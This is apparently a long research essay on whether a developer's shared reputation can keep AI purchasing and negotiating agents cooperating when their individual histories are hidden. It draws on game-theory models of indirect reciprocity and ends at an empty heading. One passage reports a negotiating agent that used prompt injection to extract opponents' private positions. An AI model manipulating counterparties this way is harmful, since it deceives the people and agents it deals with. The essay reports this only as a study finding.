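# Can a developer's reputation sustain cooperation among its AI agents when their individual histories are hidden?

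## What can a counterparty know about an AI agent it meets only once?

An AI agent is a running AI system that carries out tasks for a person or a firm, such as searching, negotiating, ordering and paying. Much of that work involves dealing with strangers. People often judge strangers by their reputation for how they have treated others. For an AI agent, the only reputation available is often that of the company that built it, which many agents share. Biologists, economists and game theorists have worked out in some detail when individual reputations keep strangers cooperating. A shared reputation works differently, and it is less clear that it can also sustain cooperation.

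Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to do its purchasing. In a market of 100,000 sellers, the agent asks sellers to hold stock about 5,000 times over its working life, and compares prices while they wait. When it decides against a seller, it can release the goods at once or keep them on hold as a fallback in case its preferred order goes wrong. The fallback is worth a little to the hotel, but it costs the seller rather more, because the seller turns away other buyers in the meantime. Each seller can see the name of the developer, the company that trained the agent's underlying model, but not how the agent treated previous sellers.

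The hotel is invented, but companies are already deploying agents that shop and negotiate. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and other companies are rolling out agents that shop for consumers. The security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in traffic from such agents over 45 days, though their share is still small (Angelo, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, 2026). Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate with suppliers at a volume no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

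A website learns little about an AI agent it meets only once. ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests so that a site can check where they come from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists the sender as "https://chatgpt.com". When the programmer Simon Willison examined a request from a ChatGPT agent, the signed data contained technical details of the request, a key identifier, a one-time string and two timestamps an hour apart, but nothing about the agent's past. With this information, a site can admit or block ChatGPT's agents as a group, but it cannot admit only the considerate ones. Some retailers accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them.

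### The donation game

Game theorists model situations like the hotel's as a donation game. One player, the donor, can cooperate by paying a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The donor can also defect by doing nothing, which leaves both with zero. All the worked examples here use b = 3 and c = 1. Releasing the goods costs the hotel 1 (the lost fallback) and gives the seller 3, so together they gain 2.

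In a single anonymous meeting, an agent acting as donor gets −1 if it gives up the goods and 0 if it keeps them. No one who deals with it later will learn what it did, so if it cares only about the hotel's payoff, it keeps the goods. The seller faces the same choice when it is the donor. Holding stock without a deposit, for a buyer who may never order, lowers the seller's payoff by 1 and raises the hotel's by 3. A seller who expects nothing in return will ask for the deposit.

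If both sides choose at the same time, they face a prisoner's dilemma, as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes. Two cooperators get b − c = 2 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one side cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Defecting therefore yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other side does. So both defect, and each gets 2 less than if both had cooperated.

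The donation game is designed to leave out the prices, contracts and courts involved in real purchases. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) argues that in a richer game, direct conflicts over payoffs get mixed up with the effects of reputation, making it hard to tell which influenced the players. In the donation game, a self-interested donor has no reason to give except for what other players will do later.

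Language models that meet only once mostly defect, as the payoffs would predict. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a set of experiments in which six models played social dilemmas against one another. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.072 when they met once and had no mechanism to help them cooperate. Only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. Tewolde grants that developers can help by prompting or training models to be kinder, but the operator of an open market cannot assume that every participant has been prompted or trained this way, or that the effect will last under pressure to earn more.

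PYMNTS, however, summarises a study led from MIT of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. Opponents routinely walked away from an agent instructed to care only about winning. But walking away works only while the bargaining is still on and the bad behaviour is obvious. A seller whose goods are already on hold cannot do this. Prompt injection means planting text in a message that the receiving model then obeys as an instruction. Another high performer in the study used it to trick opponents into revealing their private positions, and an opponent that falls for this has no reason to leave.

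### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Repeated interaction is the usual remedy for defection. In direct reciprocity, I help you today because you can help or refuse me tomorrow. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w. Two players who start by cooperating, and then copy each other's last move, earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A player who defects on such a partner earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating earns more when 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, or w is greater than 1/3. For other payoffs the threshold is c/b. Language models also respond to repeated interaction. When CoopEval let the same models face each other repeatedly, their average rose from 0.072 to 0.587.

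If the hotel's agent picks sellers at random, the chance that any given seller will meet it again is below 5%, and cooperation needs more than 33%. The agent could raise that chance by favouring a few regular suppliers, but a seller must also recognise the agent when it returns. If the seller sees only the developer's name, it cannot tell a returning agent from any other agent with that name, so it cannot reward or punish the agent for its past behaviour. A customer login would fix this for a seller that has one, since that seller could keep its own record of the hotel, but it would not help other sellers.

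Among humans, memory also limits direct reciprocity. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that direct reciprocity requires perfect recall of the last encounter, which becomes a problem in populations of middling size and above. A seller with a database has little trouble remembering, but it has too few repeat meetings and too few partners it can recognise.

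Under indirect reciprocity, I help you because somebody else will then be more likely to help me, so you and I need not meet again. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes this mechanism as relying on reputation among individuals "who may not interact again". In the first well-known model, from Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), helping improves a player's standing and refusing harms it, whoever the recipient was. In the standard set-up, which *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* also uses, other members of the population watch the donor's choice and update the donor's reputation. Later donors consult that reputation before deciding whether to help.

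In the hotel agent's case, a seller stuck with unsold goods would complain, and the next seller would read the complaint and insist on a deposit. But the next seller can connect the complaint only to the developer's name, not to this particular agent, so it counts equally against every agent with that name.

### Who decides, and who bears the loss

Talk of "the AI's reputation" runs together several parties that can have quite different interests.

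| Level | What it is | What is up for decision there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One running AI system acting for one user or firm | Whether to release these goods now |
| Model | The trained system on which many agents can run | Nothing separately; its training shapes how all those agents tend to act |
| Developer | The company that trains the model | Default behaviour, and how closely to watch the agents it can observe |
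| Deployer | The firm that configures a model and puts agents into use; sometimes the developer itself | Instructions, tools, spending limits, which agents stay in service |
| Principal | The person or firm an agent acts for | The goal, and how hard to push for it |
| Pool | The N agents that outsiders cannot tell apart because they share a developer or a deployer | Nothing; its boundary depends on what outsiders can see |

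The party named on a request may not be the one controlling the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. In the hotel's case, the chain is the principal. It may also be the deployer, if it set up the agent itself, or it may rent a finished purchasing service from a software firm that relies on another company's model.

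It matters who decides whether to defect, because the hotel gains the value of the fallback while the damage to the developer's name falls on everyone whose agents share it. If the hotel decides, or an agent faithfully serving the hotel does, others bear most of that damage. A developer that chose for all its agents at once would have to weigh all of the damage to its name. Anyone modeling agent reputation therefore has to specify who the player is before predicting what the player will do.

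*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models markets, mainly blockchain systems, in which each agent has a visible record but its controller can discard its identity. The controller can build a good reputation, wait until clients entrust the agent with enough money, take the money and start again under a new identity. It may also run many agents at once. Reputation restrains the controller only if it would lose more by giving up the old identity and rebuilding a reputation under a new one than it would gain by taking the money.

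A developer's name is much harder to discard. A large AI company cannot quickly start over under a new name, so developer-level reputation (the average past conduct of all of one developer's agents) largely avoids the problem that worries Gatta and colleagues. But the average doesn't distinguish the agent that released the goods from the agent that withheld them. Averaging over fewer agents would lose less of this information. If sellers could also see the deployer, the hotel's agent would share its reputation only with the deployer's other agents, rather than with every agent that runs on the developer's model.

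### Three information conditions

How much trouble the lumping causes depends on what becomes of the individual records. There are three cases to compare.

With *public records*, every counterparty can look up what the agent has done. Most theory on indirect reciprocity assumes this, and online marketplaces work roughly this way when new buyers consult a seller's ratings. A seller dealing with the hotel's agent could see its history of released and unreleased goods and ask for a deposit based on it.

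With *inside records*, outsiders see only the group's reputation, but someone within the group still knows who did what. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models this arrangement for human groups. Players meet at random in a population so large that no pair ever meets twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. A donor judges members of its own group by their personal reputations, and outsiders by a single value, good or bad, attached to their whole group. Masuda based this on social psychology experiments, which find that people see the members of other groups as more alike than they really are. The hotel's sellers also rely on group reputation, but they do so because nobody shows them individual records.

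The parallel is inexact because the insiders in Masuda's model are fellow members, who can refuse to help a colleague with a bad record, whereas the hotel's agent may never need a favour from another agent of the same developer. Any discipline from within would have to come from the developer or the deployer, who can correct the agent, restrict it or switch it off. They may have logs of its conduct, which would allow inside monitoring, meaning observation that outsiders cannot see.

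With *group reputation only*, nobody has a record of any individual agent's behavior. Sellers and the developer both know only how the developer's agents behave on average. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download is close to this position, since it has no logs of what the model does on other people's machines. A company also puts itself in this position if it deletes its logs to protect privacy or save money.

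All three cases have the same agents, payoffs and one-time meetings, so any difference in cooperation between them is due to information. The remaining questions are whether the group's reputation can sustain cooperation alone and, if not, how much information about individual agents must survive somewhere.

Two measures could be used to answer the second question. Visibility, written q, is the probability that a counterparty knows the agent's individual record. It is 1 with fully public records, 0 in the other two cases, and in between on a market where only some sellers check. Attribution probability, written a, suits inside monitoring better. It is the amount by which defecting raises an agent's probability of being individually flagged. If the developer can trace one defection in twenty to the agent responsible, and nobody ever flags an honest agent by mistake, then a is 0.05. Whether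 that is enough depends on what the agent gains by defecting and on how much it, or its principal, stands to lose once the agent is flagged.

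## How does reputation sustain cooperation when each agent's record is visible?

Suppose sellers could look up how the hotel's agent had treated earlier sellers. Nowak and Sigmund used simulations and then algebra to work out when a record like this makes it worthwhile for an agent to help strangers.

### Image scoring

In their model, every player has a score that all the others can see. The score starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps as a donor and falls by one when the player refuses. Receiving help leaves it unchanged. Each player also has a fixed threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. The players in between are discriminators, and those with k = 0 are the most selective ones that still help newcomers.

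The simulation started with 100 players whose thresholds were random. In each generation the computer drew 125 donor-recipient pairs, so players averaged 2.5 meetings and almost never met the same partner twice. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players then had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the threshold but not the score. (In a market, firms copying whatever earns most would have a similar effect.) After 150 generations nearly every player had a threshold of k = 0, and by generation 166 the other strategies had died out.

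Cooperation was less secure once Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand pick a new threshold at random. Among discriminators with good scores, a player that helps everybody earns the same as the others, so unconditional helpers can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can survive by exploiting them. Discriminators later drive the defectors out, and the cycle starts again. In the hotel's market, the unconditional helpers would be sellers who hold stock for anyone without checking. They do no harm while all buyers behave, but they make misbehaving profitable.

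The number of players who saw each meeting also mattered. When about ten random onlookers saw each meeting, instead of the whole population, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and only 18% of a population of 100. Word of mouth would therefore do little to sustain cooperation in a market of 100,000 sellers, who would need a record that any of them can consult.

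### How often must counterparties know the record?

To get an exact condition, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to two. A player is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. Discriminators refuse recipients they know to be bad and help everyone else, including recipients whose record they don't know. A discriminator knows a given recipient's record with probability q, the visibility.

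Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator in good standing, and compare two agents that each take one turn as donor and one as recipient. The agent that helps pays c and receives b. The agent that never helps pays nothing, but it receives b only from donors who don't know its record, which happens with probability 1 − q. Helping earns more when

b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the helper earns 2. The defector earns 1.5 if half its counterparties know its record, and 2.4 if only a fifth do. Helping earns more than defecting only if counterparties know the hotel agent's record more than a third of the time. Nowak and Sigmund compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favors helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. In their model, the probability of knowing another's record replaces the degree of relatedness.

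Passing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Others treat a defector as good until it first refuses someone, so the game must last long enough to offset that early advantage. With these payoffs and full visibility, that means more than two rounds on average. Enough counterparties must also act on the records they see.

### Why refusing a bad agent is costly

The calculation assumes that sellers will punish a bad agent, but under image scoring they have little reason to. Say the hotel's agent has a bad record and asks a seller to hold stock without a deposit. Refusing saves the seller 1 but lowers its score, whatever the buyer's record, and the next counterparty who knows about the refusal will deny the seller a benefit worth 3. At full visibility, the seller ends up 2 worse off. Refusing loses the seller more than it saves whenever q is above one third. Helping is worthwhile under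 the same condition, so a seller with reason to protect its score also has reason to help cheats.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a general test that makes the problem easy to see. Let R be 1 if observers call the donor good after an act, and 0 if they call it bad. When everyone can see reputations, helping a particular recipient pays if

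[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv > c,

where Δv is what a good name adds to the donor's future payoff. If donors discriminate and nobody takes account of the donor's own earlier reputation, Δv equals b, the value of being helped one extra time. Under image scoring the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1 for every recipient, so the left side is 3 and helping always pays. Discriminators are supposed to help the good and refuse the bad, but the test gives the same answer for both.

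Nowak and Sigmund mention this drawback. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein based an objection on it in 2001, arguing that a self-interested donor should look after its own score and ignore the recipient's. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own scores, less than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

The flaw doesn't show if nobody makes mistakes, because in a population of discriminators nobody turns bad. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors and found that image scoring could no longer support indirect reciprocity. Suppose everyone sees every record, and 2% of attempts to help fail by accident. Each accident creates a bad player, and whoever refuses to help that player also becomes bad. A donor ends up good only if its recipient was good and the help went through, so each time all players have taken a turn as donor, the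 share of good players falls to 98% of its previous level. After about 35 turns each, it has halved. A player that helps everybody avoids becoming bad this way and earns more than the discriminators, which again makes it easier for defectors to spread.

### Taking account of whom the donor refused

The obvious fix is to treat refusing to help a cheat differently from refusing to help an honest player. The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule in 1986, before image scoring was proposed. Under his rule, players start in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help someone who is also in good standing. The table compares image scoring with three rules that take the recipient's reputation into account.

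| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Against a bad recipient, the bracket in the test is now 1 − 1 = 0 under simple standing and 0 − 1 = −1 under stern judging. Helping no longer benefits the helper, and the seller can ask the hotel for a deposit without damaging its own reputation. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing remains stable when players make errors. In *Stern-Judging* (2006), Pacheco, Santos and Chalub simulated selection at several levels and found that it led to stern judging, under which helping a cheat is an offence.

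Shunning also removes the reason to help a bad recipient, since the bracket is 0 − 0. But a donor that happens to meet a bad recipient becomes bad whether or not it helps. In the simulations in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017), cooperation under shunning never rose above about 60%, even when everyone agreed on reputations.

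Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for workable norms more systematically. They let the donor's choice and the observers' judgment also depend on the donor's own reputation, which gives 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. Eight of these combinations, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and were stable against every alternative rule for acting.

The eight have a common core. A good donor helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and stays good in both cases. Any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A bad donor can recover by helping a good recipient. The norms differ only over good donors who help bad recipients, and over meetings between two bad players:

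| Norm | Good donor who helps a bad recipient | Both bad: the donor should | Both bad: verdict if it helps | Both bad: verdict if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | help | good | bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | help | good | bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | refuse | good | good |
| L4 | good | refuse | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | refuse | good | good |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | refuse | bad | good |
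| L7 (staying) | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| L8 (judging) | bad | refuse | bad | bad |

All eight norms work in the donation game, but the differences between them matter more in a market where agents play several kinds of game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 combinations in prisoner's dilemmas and two other families of games. In one of these families, a player does best to cooperate with a defector; in the other, to match its partner. All of the leading eight were stable in prisoner's dilemmas, but only L2 and L6 also did well in the other two families. Under those two norms, observers call a player good exactly when it acts as the norm prescribes. Under the other six, some players who depart from the norm keep a good reputation, and in some games such players can spread.

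### Errors and disagreements

Mistakes do surprisingly little harm to these norms as long as everyone shares them. For stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)].

Here ε is the chance that observers see a refusal as help, μₑ is the chance that intended help fails, and μ is the chance that observers reach the opposite of the verdict the norm prescribes. Even if all three are 20%, the right side is 2.6, which is below the b/c of 3 in the hotel example.

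If unnoticed refusals are the only problem, the condition becomes 1 − ε > c/b, so observers must recognise more than a third of refusals. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) also derives a rule resembling Hamilton's, with the probability of discovering a cheat in place of relatedness. The better norms remove the penalty for refusing to help cheats, but they still require nearly as much information about who cheated.

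Disagreement among observers is a more serious problem. They may see different meetings, make separate mistakes or apply different rules. An agent then has a separate reputation with each observer. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, describe these opinions with a matrix that records what each player thinks of every other player.

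Stern judging does badly here because an observer's verdict on the donor depends on what that observer thinks of the recipient. Suppose 90% of observers consider a recipient good, and each observer independently gets 2% of verdicts wrong. Then 88.4% will consider the donor good if it helps, and 88.4% will consider it bad if it refuses. Observers therefore agree less about the donor than they did about the recipient, and they will agree even less about an agent that later helps or refuses that donor. In the long run, opinion on everyone approaches an even split, and helping no longer improves an agent's chance of being helped. Under simple standing, by contrast, 98% of observers will consider a donor good if it helps, whatever they think of the recipient, so each act of help removes most earlier disagreement about the helper.

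Sasaki and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations of 400 players arranged in a ring, with error rates of 1%. When one observer judged each act for everybody, stern judging and simple standing both reached full cooperation if the benefit was large enough. When all the players watched and judged for themselves, simple standing did about as well. Stern judging sustained cooperation only when the benefit was large and players had few neighbours. Otherwise, cooperation fell to zero.

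In those simulations, however, everyone saw every act. Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and colleagues studied players who had incomplete information and made mistakes. According to IST Austria, where most of them worked, previously successful strategies failed to sustain cooperation under these conditions, and usually did not evolve at all. A tolerant norm probably can't make up for observers who miss much of what happens.

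The most direct way to restore agreement is for everyone to use the same verdict on each agent. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed this from the start. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out, their model has a central authority that records what everyone does and assigns the reputations. A marketplace could do the same by publishing one rating per agent. Some ratings would be wrong, but everyone would share the same errors, and the norms still work with a fair number of them. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explores another option, which is to replace the two labels with a finer scale so that one mistaken observation need not change an agent's reputation from good to bad.

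### How far can simple records go?

Standing and stern judging need a lot of information. To decide whether a seller was right to refuse the hotel, an observer must know the hotel's standing at the time. The hotel's standing depends on whether the sellers whose goods it had kept were in good standing, which depends on how those sellers had treated others, and so on. Most rating systems show what an agent did, but not who its partners were or what those partners had done before.

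Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, asked how much cooperation is possible when a record contains only an agent's own past acts. In their model, two strangers see each other's records and then simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l, where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

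In the simplest version, the record counts defections. Two agents cooperate if both have fewer than K defections, and otherwise both defect. K must be neither too low nor too high. Records contain errors, so if K is low, nearly every long-lived agent eventually reaches it by bad luck. If K is high, an agent with a clean record can cheat many times before others start defecting against it.

Clark and colleagues prove that a suitable K exists when g < l/(1 + l), provided that agents live long and records are rarely wrong. The share of agents in good standing can then be as high as l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, that maximum is 71%, so even where simple records work, both sides cooperate in at most about half of all meetings.

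If the record shows only my own act and not my partner's, defecting reduces my future payoffs by the same amount whether my partner was honest or a cheat. I will then cooperate with honest partners and defect on cheats only if defecting gains me less today against an honest partner than against a cheat. The payoffs must therefore satisfy the condition that g is smaller than l. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so when others join in. A business venture that fails unless both partners invest might have similar payoffs.

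In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the other player does, so g and l are equal. With b = 3 and c = 1, both are 0.5. Simple records therefore can't support cooperation in this game, at least if agents must strictly prefer what they are supposed to do. Image scoring supports cooperation only when donors are exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, and a small change in costs or visibility would end that indifference.

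A slightly more detailed record can sustain much more cooperation. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), the same three economists let the update to each player's record depend on what both players did in the meeting. Players can then sustain any action that gives them more than they could secure on their own, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. To use this result, a marketplace would log both sides of each transaction, but it would not need to trace the history of every partner's partners.

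### Whose record is it?

All these models assume that each player's acts go on its own record, which it keeps for as long as it stays in the game. If players could change identity, the threshold q > c/b would be of little use. Discriminators treat strangers as good, and Nowak and Sigmund found that evolution favours discriminators who do this whenever indirect reciprocity works. An agent that took a new name after each defection would therefore always pass as good, however many sellers checked the records.

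For reputation to sustain cooperation, the player that defects must also be the one that later needs help. The hotel's agent meets this condition if it keeps buying for the hotel and its record stays with it. But the sellers see only the developer's name, so they can't lower the agent's own score when it keeps their goods on hold.

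## What happens when only the average record of a developer's agents is visible?

A complaint about the hotel's agent counts against every agent from the same developer, so whether that agent behaves better next time depends on how much of the damage falls on it. Suppose each agent, rather than the developer, decides how to behave, and does so in the interest of its own principal.

### One act among many

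Each agent in a pool of N acts once as donor and once as recipient per round. Counterparties see only the share of the pool's agents that helped in the previous round, and they help any member of the pool with a probability equal to that share. As long as all N agents help, the share is 1 and each agent earns b − c = 2 per round.

Now one agent refuses once. It saves c. The share falls by 1/N, so in the next round each of the N agents is less likely to receive help by 1/N, and loses b/N on average. The pool as a whole loses b, which is what a defector with a fully visible record would lose by itself. But the defector bears only its own part of this, so group reputation deters it only if

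b/N > c, or b/c > N.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition holds for a pool of one or two agents. In a pool of three, an agent that defects loses exactly as much as it saves, and in a larger pool it gains by defecting.

| Agents in the pool | Defector saves | Defector loses | Other members lose in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 2.997 |

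A group average over N agents gives each agent the same incentive to help as an individual record that only one counterparty in N knows about. Nowak and Sigmund's condition for cooperation is q > c/b, where q is the probability that a counterparty knows the agent's record, c is the cost of helping, and b is the benefit to the recipient. With a group average, 1/N replaces q, so in a pool of 1,000, a self-interested agent would help only if the benefit were more than 1,000 times the cost.

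A longer memory doesn't help. If counterparties average over ten rounds instead of one, a refusal moves the average by a tenth as much but stays in it ten times as long, so the agent still loses b/N (or slightly less, if it discounts the future). The comparison between c and b/N is the same for an agent that refuses in every round, since each refusal saves c and loses b/N.

Every other agent in the pool faces the same comparison, and if they all act on it, each earns 0 instead of 2. The developer's reputation is a public good for the agents that share it, and each agent does best by leaving the others to maintain it.

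The rule assumes that counterparties respond in proportion to the average, and that a refusal does no further damage once it has dropped out of the average. Either assumption could be false.

### When refusals echo

A refusal can do more damage if the two sides keep meeting. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, model players who remember how a group has treated them but not which member did what. In each round, every player can help every other player, and the rounds go on without end. A player helps any member of a group with probability

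p = s(k/n) + r,

where n is the number of group members the player meets and k is the number who helped it in the last round. The baseline r is the probability of helping when nobody in the group helped, and s measures how strongly the player responds to the group's conduct. With n = 1, s = 1 and r = 0, this is the strategy of copying a partner's last move. Full cooperation can last only if s + r = 1, so that players always help a group whose members all helped them.

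Suppose that n = 10, s = 0.9 and r = 0.1, and that one member of a group stops helping for good. Outsiders at first help the group's members 91% of the time instead of 100%. The other nine members then receive less help and give less in return, so outsiders cut back again. According to the equations in an earlier version of the paper, Stewart and Raihani (2022), this process ends with outsiders helping 67% of the time. If b = 5 and c = 1, the defector earns 3.34 per meeting, less than the 4 it would have earned by cooperating. Under the simple rule, defection would have been the better choice, because b/c (5) is less than N (10), but the further cuts in help make it a loss.

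The players in this model don't make that comparison, however. They copy others who earn more than they do, mostly in their own group. The nine who still help receive no more than the defector does, and helping lowers their own earnings, so they earn only 2.64. A defector always earns more than the rest of its group, however much harm it does, so cooperation survives only because players sometimes copy members of other groups, where everyone still earns about 4.

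Stewart and Raihani therefore ask how many cooperative strategies can resist defectors. They call this fraction the robustness of cooperation, ρ, and for large n they find that

ρ ≈ ½ (Gα/n²)(b/c − 1),

where G is the number of groups and α is the rate at which players copy members of other groups. If players meet twice as many members of each group, robustness falls to a quarter. The population never settles down for good. It switches between long spells of cooperation and long spells of defection, and the average rate of cooperation is roughly

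ρ² / [ρ² + β(1 − ρ)²],

with β a constant that Stewart and Raihani estimate numerically (about 0.001 when b/c is 5). In their calculations with ten groups, players help the members of a group more often than not if they meet up to about 50 of them when b/c is 20, and up to about 10 when b/c is 5.

The simple rule is stricter, allowing fewer than 20 members in one case and fewer than five in the other. Part of the difference comes from the echoes and from the copying of other groups. The simple rule also gives the size at which a single refusal becomes advantageous, whereas Stewart and Raihani's limits give the size at which cooperation, averaged over a very long time, drops below one half. That is a lenient standard, since a market would meet it even if buyers kept sellers' goods 49% of the time.

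In the model, the same n agents come back in every round, so a defector keeps dealing with the players it has let down. The hotel's agent instead moves on to other sellers, who judge it by what all the developer's agents have done. A small seller might deal with only ten of those agents in a year, but it would also be a mistake to set n to ten for that reason. Stewart and Raihani tried a version closer to the hotel's case, in which players relied on the whole population's experience of a group instead of their own, and players became less willing to help.

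Group reputations can also fail to sustain cooperation when conditions change. In one calculation, the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping (b/c) fell from 5 to 2.5 while the groups stayed the same size. Where remembering individuals was moderately costly, players went from mostly helping members of other groups to mostly refusing.

### Judging a group by one member

Sellers might judge a developer by the one agent they have heard about instead of by an average. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata et al., 2024) studies this case. An observer picks a random member of a group, judges how that member treated somebody, and applies the verdict to the whole group. Donors use the group's verdict with probability p. Otherwise they look up the recipient's own reputation, which lowers their payoff by η each time.

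Judging a pool of N agents by one random member deters each agent no more than judging the pool by its average. An agent that refuses loses b if the observer picks it, which happens with probability 1/N, and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is again b/N. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, the groups are infinitely large, so the expected loss is zero.

They nevertheless found conditions under which group verdicts led to more cooperation than individual reputations. At first they assumed that everyone was a discriminator and could not switch strategies. They compared nine arrangements, in which individual reputations and group verdicts could each be private, shared within groups or fully public. Cooperation was highest when donors relied on whichever kind of reputation people shared more widely. Most of their analysis uses stern judging, which works poorly when people disagree about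 reputations, so a public group verdict can help despite being crude, because everyone shares it.

This advantage disappeared when players could also copy those who always help or always refuse. With b = 3, c = 1, error rates of 2% and all reputations public, discriminators who used only individual reputations could resist defectors from a wide range of starting points. The range shrank as p rose. At p = 0.67 and at p = 1, the only stable outcome was for everyone to defect.

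Nowak and Sigmund's condition helps to explain the figure of 0.67. If group verdicts give an individual agent no incentive to cooperate, its only incentive comes from the fraction 1 − p of meetings in which donors check the recipient's own record. With these payoffs, the condition requires that fraction to exceed one third, so p must stay below two thirds. Cooperation was high in the first set of results because defectors were ruled out, which an open market can't do.

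Donors may come to rely on the group's average record without noticing. If checking individual records takes enough effort, donors who go by the group do better than those who check, and the habit spreads. The habit does no harm while everyone is helping, but it leaves the population open to defectors, and Kawakatsu and colleagues compare it to a Trojan horse. Stewart and Raihani similarly found that as remembering individuals took more effort, their players kept track of fewer people and lumped the others into larger groups.

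Once sellers are used to stereotyping, making individual records cheaper again may not stop them. In one of Kawakatsu and colleagues' set-ups, players who were used to stereotyping kept doing it about 85% of the time until η fell to 0.35, then suddenly stopped. A marketplace that wants sellers to check individual agents would do well to make checking cheap from the start.

### Stereotyping while individual records remain

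A newer model seems to suggest the opposite. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, repeated Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search for stable cooperative combinations of norm and strategy, but allowed for stereotyping. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, they found 25 such combinations without stereotyping and 60 at its highest level. Eight of the additional combinations do about as well as the leading eight and use the same norms, differing only in what a bad donor does when it meets a bad recipient.

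But the stereotyping in this model is very limited. Nearly everyone follows one strategy, and a few newcomers follow another. When a newcomer acts as donor, it sometimes goes by the average reputation of the majority instead of the recipient's own. All donors, including the newcomers, still have individual reputations, and the majority still consults them. A newcomer that refuses to help good recipients therefore loses its own good reputation, and the loss isn't averaged across a group.

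Stereotyping here makes it harder for one kind of conditional cooperator to displace another, so more kinds count as stable. It gives no extra protection against players who always refuse, because, as Wei and colleagues point out, such players refuse whatever they know about the group. The additional kinds could already withstand these players without stereotyping. The result is therefore not evidence that sellers could rely on the developer's name alone.

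The phrase "collective reputation" can mislead in a similar way. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. A player considers the rest of its group good if it considers at least a fraction λ of those members good, so it needs a separate opinion of each one.

In simulations by Wei and colleagues, cooperation did best at moderate values of λ. The 60 players, a third of whom never contributed, played in groups of ten. At λ = 0.9, players using four of the leading eight norms considered more than 70% of the non-contributors good, because hardly any group met the standard and those norms let a bad player regain a good name by refusing to contribute to a bad group. At any value of λ, though, observers judge a player by its own contributions, so what it loses by not contributing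 doesn't shrink as the group grows. Sellers with this much information about the hotel's agent would have its individual record and wouldn't need the developer's name.

### Four sellers, one reputation

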